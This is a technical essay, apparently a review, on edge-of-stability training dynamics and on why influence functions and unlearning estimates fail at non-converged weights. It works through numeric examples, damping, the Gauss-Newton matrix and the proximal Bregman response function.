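The first half is the multiplier again, with curvature 2/η + y. In the second half, α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness's gradient. The x² term comes from the third derivatives of the loss. When the weights swing a distance x across a valley of curvature λ, their loss is on average ½λx² above the valley floor, so moving to where the valley is less curved lowers the loss, and lowers it more when x is larger.

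The sharpness therefore cycles around 2/η. At η = 0.01 and a sharpness of 202, the multiplier is −1.02 and the swing doubles in about 35 steps. Once the swing is wide enough, the sharpness starts to fall. At 198 the multiplier is −0.98, the swing halves in about 34 steps, and progressive sharpening raises the sharpness again. Damian and colleagues prove that, under conditions they checked in experiments, gradient descent stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their analysis covers only one unstable direction, but Cohen and colleagues found that the next few eigenvalues also climb to about 2/η.

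*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) introduced an equation for the time-averaged path that can handle several such directions. With one sharp direction and a mean squared swing of σ², the average position moves along

−(∇J + ½σ²∇λ).

If the weights keep oscillating but their average stops moving, the two terms in the equation must cancel, so the gradient of the training loss equals −½σ²∇λ, which is generally not zero. Training would then have settled at the lowest loss available under a limit on sharpness. Removing an example and retraining would move this point by an amount that depends on the learning rate and on how sharpness changes with the weights, neither of which appears in the influence formula. This is an inference from the equation, and no study has tested it on an edit.

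These accounts describe what happens near the limit. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, asks why training is drawn to it from any starting point, and the core of the answer is short. A gradient step d changes the loss by

−½‖d‖²(2/η − r),

where r is an average of the curvature along the step. Add this up over a run. The loss can fall only by a limited amount, so if the weights keep moving, the average of r, weighted by squared step length, must approach 2/η. Suppose η = 0.01 and the loss falls by 2 in total. When the squared step lengths add up to 0.04, the average curvature is 100. When they add up to 0.4, it is 190. A run whose steps die out quickly can stay well below the limit. The proof needs a smooth loss, which excludes ReLU networks, and does not predict how long the curvature remains near 2/η.

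*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, November 2026) shows that the central flow and rod flow models can both be derived from Litman's analysis. It separates three time scales: the flip from step to step, the slower growth and shrinking of the swings, and the slow drift of their centre. Central flow averages over the first two. Rod flow treats consecutive weights as the two ends of a rod and averages over only the flips, so it also reproduces the growth and shrinking of the swings.

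### Minibatches and adaptive optimisers

Most training uses minibatches, and Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, studied how sharpness behaves there. They measured the curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's gradient, and averaged the results with more weight on larger gradients. This "batch sharpness" rose to 2/η and hovered there at every batch size they tried. The sharpness of the full loss levelled off below 2/η, and smaller batches lowered it further. They conclude that training settles at places that are not stationary points, because the algorithm's instability stops sharpness from increasing before the shape of the loss would.

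A run can oscillate without being at this edge. In the five-number example, sampling noise keeps θ moving at a learning rate of 0.1, although every batch has a curvature of 1, far below the limit of 20. Andreyev and Beneventano distinguish the two cases by raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch mid-run. Oscillations caused by noise get somewhat larger and settle again, whereas at the edge the same change throws the weights out of their valley and the loss surges.

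Other optimisers have different sharpness limits. Momentum adds part of the previous step to the current one, and Cohen and colleagues calculate that the most common version, at a strength of 0.9, raises the limit from 2/η to 3.8/η. In their experiments, the sharpness rose to each method's limit. Adam and AdamW scale the step for each weight separately, so their limit applies to the sharpness after the same rescaling. Regis and Chewi report that this rescaled sharpness also stabilises, and they derive central flows for both optimisers.

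### What becomes of one example's effect

Removing an example does more than displace the weights once, because its gradient is then missing from every step that would have used it. Litman derives an exact rule for the gap δ between two full-batch runs that start from the same weights and use different data. Along one direction, with a constant curvature λ and a constant difference g between the two gradients, the rule reduces to

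δₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)δₜ + ηg.

If the multiplier lies strictly between −1 and 1, the gap settles at g/λ. The influence formula gives the same value, since it divides a gradient by a curvature. Outside that range, the gap never settles. The table uses η = 0.01 and g = 1.

| Curvature λ | Multiplier | A single displacement of 1, after 1,000 steps | Gap δ after 1,000 steps | Influence formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
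| 200 | −1 | still 1, with its sign flipping each step | 0, then 0.01 one step later | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.00004 | 1.00 | 1 |
| −1 | 1.01 | about 21,000 | about 21,000 | −1 |

At a curvature of 1, the effect of any single disturbance fades as training continues, and the formula is right. The exception is a disturbance in the last few steps, which has not had time to fade.

At a curvature of 200, the true answer is either zero or twice the formula's estimate, depending on whether the run stopped after an even or an odd number of steps. Averaging the last two sets of weights would give 0.005, so in this simple model the formula is right about the centre of the oscillation but wrong about the final weights. Litman proves that when the multiplier stays between −1 and 0, steady pushes cancel instead of accumulating. The error is therefore bounded, but small distances matter more where the curvature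 is high. A shift of 0.01 at a curvature of 200 changes the slope by 2, as much as a shift of 2 does at a curvature of 1.

At a curvature of −1, the formula has the wrong sign and misses almost all of the effect. A real gap would not grow 21,000-fold in a straight line, since the curvature changes once the weights have moved far enough. But the example is not extreme, because −1 is only a two-hundredth of the sharpness here in magnitude, well within the range Cai and colleagues measured in language models.

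An estimate of how one training example changed the final weights therefore has to account for when the example was used, the learning rates that followed, and the curvature along the training path, as well as the final Hessian.

### Which examples gain from the edge

The sharpest direction matters more for some training examples than for others. In June 2026, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues tested this in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* by splitting training runs in two. They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch steps and a learning rate of 0.01. When the sharpness first reached 200, one copy continued unchanged. The other continued at half the learning rate, which raised its sharpness limit to 400 and took it off the edge of stability until its sharpness rose to the new limit.

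They followed four groups of 50 images:

- typical images close to the average of their class
- ambiguous images near the boundary between the classes
- images artificially pushed far away from the opposite class
- typical images with the wrong label

After equal amounts of training, measured as learning rate times steps, the copy at the edge had a lower loss on the distant and the mislabelled images, while the copy that had left the edge did better on the typical and the ambiguous ones.

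Self-stabilisation accounts for this. At the edge, the weights drift towards lower sharpness, and a group gains if that drift also lowers its own loss. Kwag and colleagues used the alignment between a group's gradient and the sharpest direction as a practical measure of whether it does. For the distant images, the alignment came close to its maximum of 1 when training reached the edge, while for ambiguous images it stayed below 0.2. Pushing the images equally far in random directions destroyed the alignment and most of the advantage, so distance alone is not enough. The group's gradient also has to last. With cross-entropy, it fades once the network classifies an image confidently, so only the mislabelled images gained.

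The pattern also appears in unaltered data, but more weakly. Across all 10,000 images, the rank correlation between an image's distance from its class average and its alignment with the sharpest direction was −0.11 during progressive sharpening and 0.39 at the edge of stability.

The examples that people ask to remove, such as mislabelled or planted data, are often atypical. If their gradients point along the direction in which displacements change sign at each step instead of shrinking, their effects on the final weights may be the hardest to estimate, although no study has tested this.

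Two findings by Kwag and colleagues limit the inference. The correlation of 0.39 holds at the onset of the edge of stability, but it turned negative later in training. The trade-off between groups also faded as they added classes, and with five or ten classes every group did better away from the edge. They suggest that with more classes several sharp directions compete, which a measure based on only one direction doesn't capture.

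### Leaving the edge

A network can pass through this regime and still converge. Regis and Chewi list several studies of convergence under unstable learning rates, including one by Zhu and colleagues from 2023 that uses a minimalist example. A loss with two weights is enough to see how it works:

J(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

Every point with ab = 1 is a minimum, and the sharpness there is a² + b². Each gradient step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where η is the learning rate and r = ab − 1 is the error. So while the error is nonzero, the two weights get closer in size and the nearby minima become less sharp. If training starts very close to a = 15, b = 1/15, where the sharpness is 225, with a learning rate of 0.01, the error first grows by about a quarter per step. The growing error brings the sharpness below 200. The error then shrinks to zero, and training ends at a minimum with a sharpness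 of roughly 170.

Even this ending causes a problem for the influence formula. The minima form a curve along which the loss is flat, so the Hessian cannot be inverted. Where training stops on the curve also depends on how large the earlier swings were, and the final Hessian contains no information about them.

Lowering the learning rate is the usual way to leave the edge of stability. At η = 0.001, the stability limit on curvature is 2,000, and a displacement at a curvature of 200 has a multiplier of 0.8, so it falls below one per cent of its size in 21 steps. Displacements in shallow directions shrink more slowly at the lower rate. At a curvature of 1, a displacement keeps 37 per cent of its size after 1,000 steps, whereas the higher rate would have left almost nothing. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training can therefore stop displacements in sharp directions from flipping sign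 but leave those in shallow directions only partly corrected.

Lowering the learning rate may keep a network below the stability limit only temporarily. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate by a third in a run at the edge, the sharpness immediately began to rise and continued until it reached the new limit. With cross-entropy, however, sharpness usually drops at the end of training, because the loss flattens as predictions become confident. Many finished language models may also be below the limit when they are edited, since the runs that Cai and colleagues studied were often near it before the final learning-rate decay but well below it after a large enough cut.

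Edits that take gradient steps face the same limit. If training at a learning rate of 0.01 left a sharpness of 200, an edit at 0.02 has a multiplier of −3 in the sharpest direction, so the weights will oscillate with growing swings whatever data the edit uses. An edit at 0.001 is stable, but if the network was still at the edge, it also restarts progressive sharpening. Some of the change in the model would then come from further training unrelated to the forget set.

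### Does the edge cause edits to fail?

No study so far seems to link this regime directly to failed edits. The nearest evidence comes from methods that trace an example's effect through the recorded training steps. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu et al., 2026) compared such estimates with the measured effect of leaving an example out of one step. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 0.21 at 0.001. The paper attributes the loss of accuracy to treating each step as linear, an error that grows with the learning rate and the number of later steps. A higher learning rate also brings training closer to the edge of stability, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the edge from that of the linear approximation.

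Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, carried a derivative back through a language model's training and found that it grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step, until many scores overflowed. Multipliers slightly outside the range from −1 to 1 would produce such growth, but they could come from negative curvature as easily as from curvature above the limit.

For unlearning, Chang and Khanna (2026) come closest to answering this question in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*. They analyse when updates that lower the loss on the retain set and raise it on the forget set drive the weights away from the original solution. They find that this depends on how closely the curvatures of different examples align. The curvatures of memorised examples align poorly, which makes those examples easier to forget. To test this, they added noise to CIFAR-10 images so that the network had to memorise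 more. After 450 unlearning steps, the loss on the forget set was 2.5 with the least noise and 5.6 with the most.

This makes atypical examples less of a worry, since data whose influence is hard to calculate may still be easy to unlearn. However, a high loss on the forget set does not show that the network matches one retrained without it. Chang and Khanna also assume that unlearning starts at a minimum where every example has a zero gradient, so their theory does not cover a network left at the edge of stability. The split runs of Kwag and colleagues would allow a direct test, which would apply the same edit to both copies, retrain each from the split without the forget set, and compare the errors.

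## What goes wrong in the influence formula away from a minimum?

The influence formula can still be computed for a network that is not at a minimum, because the example's gradient exists there and the Hessian usually has an inverse. But the derivation no longer gives the resulting vector a meaning, because it relies on a curve of minima and no such curve passes through these weights. Comparing the vector with a Newton step helps interpret it, since a Newton step can start from any weights.

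### Finishing and removal

Let θˢ be the weights at which training stopped, and let g be the residual gradient, meaning the gradient of the full training loss at θˢ. Taking out the example z changes the loss to J(θ) − ℓ(z, θ)/N. At θˢ, this new loss has the gradient g − ∇ℓ/N and the Hessian H₋ = H − ∇²ℓ/N. The Newton step is therefore

−H₋⁻¹(g − ∇ℓ/N) = −H₋⁻¹g + (1/N) H₋⁻¹∇ℓ.

The term −H₋⁻¹g finishes the interrupted training, and the other term removes z. At a minimum, g is zero, so only the removal term is left. The influence formula keeps only the removal term, with H in place of H₋, even when g is not zero.

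Koh and Liang make this split in an appendix. They show that, for weights close to a minimum, the Newton step is roughly the sum of −H⁻¹g, which is the same for every z, and the formula's estimate for z.

In a large dataset, the residual gradient, which the formula leaves out, can be far larger than the term the formula keeps. Zhang and colleagues measured a residual gradient of about 0.70 on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. Removing one image changes the gradient of the loss by that image's gradient divided by the number of images. This change would be as large as the residual gradient only if the image's gradient were more than a million times as large as the residual gradient.

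### The five numbers, stopped early

Suppose we again train the one-weight model on 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, starting from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, and stop after two steps. The gradient is θ − 4, so the first step moves θ to 2 and the second moves it to 3. The minimum is at θ = 4, so the residual gradient at θ = 3 is −1.

The formula predicts the effect of removing the 8 by dividing the gradient of the 8's error, 3 − 8 = −5, by five. This gives a move of −1, from 3 to 2. But 3 is the mean of the other four numbers, so the weights are already at the minimum of the reduced loss, and a Newton step on that loss does not move them. The reduced loss has a curvature of 0.8, so the step's two parts cancel, with finishing the training contributing 1/0.8 = +1.25 and removing the 8 contributing −1/0.8 = −1.25.

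At a minimum of a convex loss, "the effect of removing the 8" has one meaning. Here it has several.

| Comparison | θ with the 8 | θ without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps from 0 in both cases | 3 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| The stopped model against full training without the 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Full training in both cases | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Influence formula at the stopped weights | 3 | 2 | −1 |

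Comparing the two models after two steps each shows what the owner would have had with the same training budget if the 8 had never been in the data. Someone who retrains until the loss stops falling and compares the result with the model in use will find no effect. The formula was derived for comparing two fully trained models.

The formula agrees with that comparison only by luck. If we remove the 0 instead, full training moves the weight from 4 to 5, an effect of +1, while the formula at θ = 3 gives 3/5 = +0.6. Because training stopped at 3, below the minimum at 4, the formula understates the pull of the 0 and overstates the pull of the 8. For the 8, this error happens to offset the error from using a curvature of 1 instead of 0.8.

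A more general formula corrects the pull. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, derive it without assuming a zero gradient. Without damping, it reads

(1/N) H⁻¹(∇ℓ + ∇²ℓ Δ), where Δ = −H⁻¹g.

Δ is the Newton step that would finish the training on all the data, and the extra term estimates how the gradient of z would change over that step. In the example, Δ is 1, so the gradient of the 8 becomes −5 + 1 = −4 and the estimate becomes −0.8, which is what the ordinary formula gives at the true minimum. Wei and colleagues note that earlier work drops the extra term because it is small near a stationary point, and they also drop it in their main experiments.

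The residual gradient causes a more direct problem for unlearning, because the shortcut from the first section, which computes the retain set's gradient sum from the forget set alone, works only at a minimum. At θ = 3, the gradients of the five errors are 3, 1, −1, −3 and −5. The retain set's four gradients add up to 0, but the shortcut gives 5. A Newton step with the true sum leaves θ at 3, while a step with the shortcut's sum moves it to 1.75.

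### Why the formula can still rank examples

The finishing term is nearly the same whichever example we remove, so omitting it may have little effect on comparisons between examples. The next table shows the results of removing each of the five numbers in turn and continuing training from θ = 3 until it converges.

| Number removed | Move predicted by the formula | Actual move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.6 | +2 |
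| 2 | +0.2 | +1.5 |
| 4 | −0.2 | +1 |
| 6 | −0.6 | +0.5 |
| 8 | −1 | 0 |

Each actual move equals 1.25 times the prediction plus 1.25, so the correlation between the two columns is 1. Yet the formula gets the sign wrong for the 4 and the 6, and it predicts its largest move for the 8, which actually causes no move. The predictions therefore show reliably which numbers pull θ up more than others, but adding one of them to the weights does not reliably imitate retraining.

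Koh and Liang tested the influence formula on a network that had not converged, a small convolutional image classifier with 2,616 weights, trained on a tenth of the MNIST digits. After the first 500,000 training steps, another 500,000, each using all the training images, lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. They picked a test image that the network had misclassified and the 100 training images with the largest predicted influence on it. For each of these training images, they removed it from the training set, continued training from the stopped weights for 30,000 steps, and measured the change in the test image's loss. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

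The result shows that the formula can give real information about a non-converged network, but not that the predicted changes had the right size. A correlation is unaffected by any amount common to all the removals, and the effect of 30,000 further steps is largely the same for every removal. The test also favoured the formula, because Koh and Liang retrained from the stopped weights rather than from scratch and looked only at the images with the largest predicted influence, for which noise in the retraining matters least. Later studies of other networks found much weaker agreement with retraining.

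### Negative curvature and damping

The five-number loss curves upwards everywhere, so the example leaves out the other broken condition. Take a direction in which the training loss has a curvature of −0.01 and the error on z has a slope of 0.1. Removing z should let the weights drift towards higher error on z, which is the positive direction. The formula divides 0.1 by −0.01 and gives −10. (The factor 1/N is left out here.)

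The minus sign appears because the loss along this direction, −0.005x², has a maximum instead of a minimum. Reducing the weight of z by ε changes the loss to −0.005x² − 0.1εx and moves the maximum from x = 0 to x = −10ε, which is the shift the formula gives. But at x = 0 the new loss decreases in the positive x direction, so gradient descent would move the model the opposite way.

Damping adds a positive number to every curvature. The table shows the result for the same slope of 0.1 in three directions.

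| Damping | Curvature −0.01 | Curvature 0.01 | Curvature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.005 | −20 | 6.7 | 0.10 |
| 0.011 | 100 | 4.8 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Too little damping makes the estimate worse by doubling it in the wrong direction. Once the damping exceeds 0.01, the estimate has the right sign, but its size depends almost entirely on the damping. Going from 0.011 to 0.02 changes it tenfold, and the data can't be used to determine which size is correct. More damping also shrinks the estimates in directions of low positive curvature, where the undamped formula needs no correction.

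With very strong damping, curvature has a negligible effect on the score. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on adjusting a model's internal activations, points out that the score then reduces to the similarity between the gradient of the training example and the gradient of the quantity one wants to explain.

Wei and colleagues justify damping in two ways. If the damping is larger than the absolute value of the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue, the quadratic approximation of the loss has a minimum. Damping also keeps the predicted change in the weights small, so that they stay in the region where the approximation is accurate.

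In practice, the damping is sometimes far too weak to make every curvature positive. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports a ResNet whose most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while the damping was of the order of 0.0001, which barely changes that eigenvalue. Damping of more than 5 would make every curvature positive, but it would also shrink the estimate more than 500-fold in a direction with a curvature of 0.01.

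One proposed fix is to restrict the calculation to the directions with the largest absolute curvature and leave the weights fixed in all the others. This avoids dividing by numbers close to zero. But a direction with a curvature of −5 may well be kept, and the estimate along it still has the wrong sign.

Even when damping works numerically, it changes what the formula estimates. Bae and colleagues show that adding λ to every eigenvalue is equivalent to adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² to the loss. The formula then estimates where the weights would go without z if moving away from their current position were penalized. This resembles retraining for a limited number of steps, which is why some later methods derive the damping from the length of training.

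### The Gauss-Newton matrix

The other common repair replaces the Hessian itself. For a network with a single output f, the Hessian of the error on one example is

∇²ℓ = ℓ″ ∇f∇fᵀ + ℓ′ ∇²f,

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the error with respect to the output. The Gauss-Newton matrix G keeps the first term, averaged over the training examples, and drops the second. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the output, so ℓ″ is never negative. The matrix ∇f∇fᵀ has no negative eigenvalues either, which means that any negative curvature in the Hessian comes from the term that G leaves out.

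The two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² from the last section shows the difference. The model's output is f = ab, which is 0.75 too low at a = b = 0.5. If both weights grow equally, the first term contributes a curvature of 0.5 and the second −0.75, so the Hessian's curvature in that direction is −0.25, while G's is 0.5. If one weight grows while the other shrinks at the same rate, the Hessian's curvature is 0.75, but G's is 0 because the output does not change to first order. G therefore needs damping to be invertible, but any positive amount is enough.

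At a point where ab = 1, the error is zero, so ℓ′ vanishes and the two matrices agree. Replacing H with G therefore changes little for a network that fits all its training data closely. A language model can never predict every next word with certainty, so on many examples ℓ′ is not close to zero, and the matrices can differ even at a true minimum.

G is also the Hessian one would get if the network's outputs were exactly linear in its weights, with the slopes they have at θˢ. With G, the influence formula describes how this simplified model would respond to the loss of z.

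### A question to which the formula is the answer

Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix began as numerical fixes. In 2022, Bae and colleagues showed that the repaired formula has a precise meaning if one changes the loss. They call the new target the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the set of weights θ that minimises

(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

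The sum runs over all training examples and replaces the training loss. Each Dᵢ compares the current output y on example i with the output yˢ that the network gave when training stopped:

Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ).

This quantity, called a Bregman divergence, measures how far the error at y lies above the tangent drawn at yˢ. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so Dᵢ is never negative, and it is zero when the output has not changed. For squared error, Dᵢ is ½(y − yˢ)², which does not depend on the correct answer. Cross-entropy behaves similarly. If the stopped network gives the right class of an image a probability of 0.7, raising that probability to 0.99 reduces the ordinary loss, whereas any departure from 0.7 increases Dᵢ. Minimising the sum therefore amounts to training the network on its own earlier predictions.

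The term −ε ℓ(z, θ) pushes the weights towards a higher error on z, as in the original derivation, and ε = 1/N again corresponds to removing z completely. The last term, which is the counterpart of damping, penalizes large changes in the weights, including changes that would leave the predictions on the training data intact.

When ε is zero, only the divergences and the penalty remain. These terms are all nonnegative and equal zero at θˢ, so the stopped weights are a global minimum of this objective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that this holds whether or not training converged. The objective's gradient at θˢ is therefore zero, as the derivation requires.

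The curvature condition is met too. In the Hessian of Dᵢ, the term with ∇²f is multiplied by the difference between ℓ′ at the current output and ℓ′ at the old one. At θˢ that difference is zero, so the Hessian of the whole objective there is exactly G + λI, where I is the identity matrix. All its eigenvalues are positive when λ is. The implicit function theorem then gives

θˢ + (1/N)(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θˢ),

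which is the formula with both repairs. For the PBRF, the Gauss-Newton matrix is no longer an approximation, and the remaining errors come from following a straight line to ε = 1/N and from inverting the matrix imperfectly.

For the five numbers, with θˢ = 3 and no damping, the objective for removing the 8 is

½(θ − 3)² − (1/5) · ½(θ − 8)².

Its slope is zero where (θ − 3) − (θ − 8)/5 = 0, which gives θ = 1.75. The move from 3 to 1.75, a change of −1.25, is exactly the removal part of the Newton step. The influence formula's straight-line estimate of this change is −1, which, as in the first section, is only four fifths of the right size.

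Schioppa and colleagues get the same number by a different argument. They prove that if the Hessian is invertible, the undamped formula with the true Hessian follows a curve along which the gradient of the reweighted loss stays equal to the residual gradient. In the example, the residual gradient is −1, and the loss without the 8, still divided by five, has that gradient at θ = 1.75. For a model whose outputs are linear in its weights, the two descriptions always agree without damping. In other networks they can differ, because Schioppa and colleagues use the Hessian and the other description uses the Gauss-Newton matrix.

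### Does the new question fit the answer too well?

Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF uses a non-standard objective "chosen specifically to be closer to influence functions". Nobody trains a network on this objective for its own sake. If a formula fails to predict retraining, one can always look for another quantity that it does predict, so its success on that quantity is unsurprising.

Bae and colleagues had already argued that retraining is not the right standard for an unfinished network. Much of the change it produces comes from training for longer, which they call "simply a nuisance" for someone who wants to know what z did. In their example of a partly trained classifier, retraining without one point shifts the boundary between the classes everywhere to fit the other points better, while the influence estimate changes it mainly near the removed point. They add that common uses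 of influence estimates, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not need an exact prediction of retraining.

The two groups agree that the effect of extra training should not count as an effect of z, but they disagree about how to remove it. Wei and colleagues keep the ordinary loss and train the stopped model further twice, once with all the data and once without z. They subtract the first result from the second and average the difference over many random orders of the training data. In the five-number example, two more steps with all the data lead from 3 to 3.75, while the run without the 8 stays at 3, so the effect is −0.75. After one step it would be −0.5, and with unlimited further training it approaches −1. The result therefore depends on how long the further training lasts, and Wei and colleagues do not settle how long it should be.

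Even with unlimited further training, the answer is −1, while the PBRF gives −1.25. The PBRF measures the pull of the 8 at the weight where training stopped, and further training measures it at the weight that training would eventually have reached. There is a case for the PBRF if the stopped model is the one in use and nobody will train it again.

The argument about nuisance is convincing when the aim is to explain a model or rank its training data. It is weaker for unlearning, where the aim is the model that training without the forget set would have produced. In the example, that model has θ = 2.25 if the training is equally short and θ = 3 if it is complete. The PBRF gives 1.75, which is below both. This is closer to 2.25 than the unedited model's θ = 3, but if the target is 3, the unedited model already matches it and the edit makes it worse. Schioppa and colleagues raise the same concern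 about the curve in their theorem, because retraining on the changed loss is not guaranteed to end at the point the formula predicts.

Even so, the PBRF has become the usual justification for applying influence functions to large networks. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues relied on it for language models with up to 52 billion weights. To make G manageable, they treated the layers as independent and simplified the matrix within each layer, then checked these shortcuts against the PBRF. *Steering by Influence* (2026) still cites the PBRF as the reason the damped Gauss-Newton formula is meaningful at weights that are neither optimal nor stationary.

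Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how well the PBRF itself captures the training phenomena they wanted to understand. Because it describes only small changes around the trained weights, they expect it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits (groups of weights that together carry out a computation). If a document helped trigger such an event early in training, the PBRF could assign that document little influence, even though a model trained without it might have turned out quite differently.

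## How much of the failure of influence functions comes from unfinished training?

Koh and Liang's small network had not converged, yet the influence formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of retraining. Later studies repeated the test on other networks and often found correlations near zero. Most of those networks had not converged either, but the studies also differed in network size, weight decay and how they approximated the Hessian, and their retraining results were often unreliable. Unfinished training is therefore one of several possible causes of the failure.

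### How researchers score the formula

The oldest test of influence functions is leave-one-out retraining. Researchers remove one training example, train again, and record how the loss on a test example changes. They repeat this for a few dozen training examples and calculate the correlation between the recorded changes and those the influence function predicted. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two lists follow a straight line, while the Spearman correlation compares only their order. Neither changes if every prediction is ten times too large or off by the same amount.

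Removing one example from a large dataset changes very little, so newer studies often use the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well influence scores predict the effect of removing many examples at once. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, drew 100 random subsets, each with half of the training data. They trained networks on each subset from several random starts and averaged the results for a given test example. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its members' influence scores, and the linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between the 100 predictions and the 100 averages. The test takes a lot of computation, and for the language model GPT-2 alone they had to fine-tune 1,000 models.

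The last section showed that predictions made at unfinished weights can be wrong even when they correlate perfectly with the effects of leave-one-out retraining. They can also be wrong when the linear datamodeling score is perfect. In the earlier example with the numbers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, we can score each number by how far it pulls θ upwards. At the minimum, θ = 4, the number 8 has a score of (8 − 4)/5 = 0.8. If training stops at θ = 3, its score is 1, and every other number's score is also 0.2 higher. The prediction for any pair of numbers therefore rises by 0.4, so the order of the pairs stays the same. Full training on a pair ends at its mean, so both sets of scores rank the pairs perfectly, and the linear datamodeling score is 1 in both cases. In a neural network, however, stopping early can shift some examples' scores more than others and so lower the correlation.

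### The case that influence functions are fragile

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the formula on networks of increasing size. They began with Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, and a network small enough for them to compute the Hessian exactly. They trained it for 60,000 steps, using all the data at each step, and then retrained it from those weights for 7,500 steps with one example removed. The Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth, which may make the formula's linear approximation less accurate.

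The next table shows their Pearson correlations for larger networks trained with weight decay. Each correlation uses the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images predicted to influence it most.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, 2,600 weights | 0.95 | – |
| LeNet, 44,000 weights | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
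| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Most of the correlations were lower for a test image with a median loss. In the small convolutional network, agreement was much weaker for training images with less predicted influence, so Koh and Liang's choice of the top 100 had made the formula look more accurate. Weight decay did not always help, and the VGG13 correlation on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.67 to 0.79 without it. Basu and colleagues concluded that influence functions in deep learning are fragile.

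Unfinished training was suspected mainly on ImageNet, where a ResNet50 gave correlations below 0.15 for both test images. Each retraining run lasted two epochs. When the original network was trained for two more epochs without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing one image out of 1.2 million is unlikely to change the loss by that much. The network's gradient norm was 20.18, compared with 15.89 for a standard pretrained ResNet50, so by this measure it was not unusually far from converging.

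The Iris results are harder to blame on unfinished training. Long training on the full dataset leaves no minibatch noise, and the exact Hessian rules out a poor solver, yet the correlation without weight decay was still only 0.51. Convergence may still matter, however. If the loss was cross-entropy and the network could classify every flower correctly, the loss had no minimum at finite weights unless weight decay created one. The network trained without weight decay, which the formula predicted badly, may therefore have had no minimum to reach. No study has tested this explanation.

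### Five gaps between retraining and the formula

Bae and colleagues introduced the PBRF as part of an attempt to explain these failures. They placed four intermediate calculations between cold-start retraining and the influence formula, so that each step introduces one source of disagreement.

| Source | What changes at this step |
|---|---|
| Warm start | Retraining starts from the trained weights instead of the initial ones |
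| Proximity | The loss gains the penalty on moving the weights that damping implies |
| Non-convergence | The PBRF objective replaces the training loss, which makes the trained weights a minimum |
| Linearisation | The network's outputs become linear in the weights, and the loss becomes quadratic |
| Solver | An iterative method approximates the matrix inverse |

The warm-start gap exists because a neural network's loss has many minima. Gradient descent tends to end at one near its starting point, so two runs on the same reduced data can reach different minima if they start from different weights. With a strictly convex loss, they would reach the same one.

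In the five-number example, suppose training stopped at θ = 3 and we remove the 8. Full retraining reaches 3 from any starting point, so the warm-start gap is zero, and without damping the proximity gap is also zero. The PBRF gives 1.75, so the non-convergence gap is 1.25. The formula gives 2, so the linearisation error is 0.25. These add up to 1.5, but the formula's answer differs from the retrained value by only 1, because the non-convergence gap lowers θ and the linearisation error raises it. The sum of the gaps is an upper limit on the total disagreement, and each gap's share of the sum is only a rough guide to how much it contributes to that disagreement.

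For each model, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and carried out all the calculations for each removal. They measured each gap as the average distance between the outputs of the two resulting networks on the training data. If the original training lasted 200 epochs, each warm-start calculation ran for another 100 and each cold-start run lasted 300, so that both had the same total length.

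The table gives their averages for most of the models. A multilayer perceptron is a plain network of fully connected layers, and an autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. The last column is calculated from the others and shows non-convergence as a share of the sum.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation and solver | Share |
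|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, Concrete (regression) | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.001 | 50% |
| Perceptron, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.001 | 50% |
| Perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.007 | 11% |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 24% |
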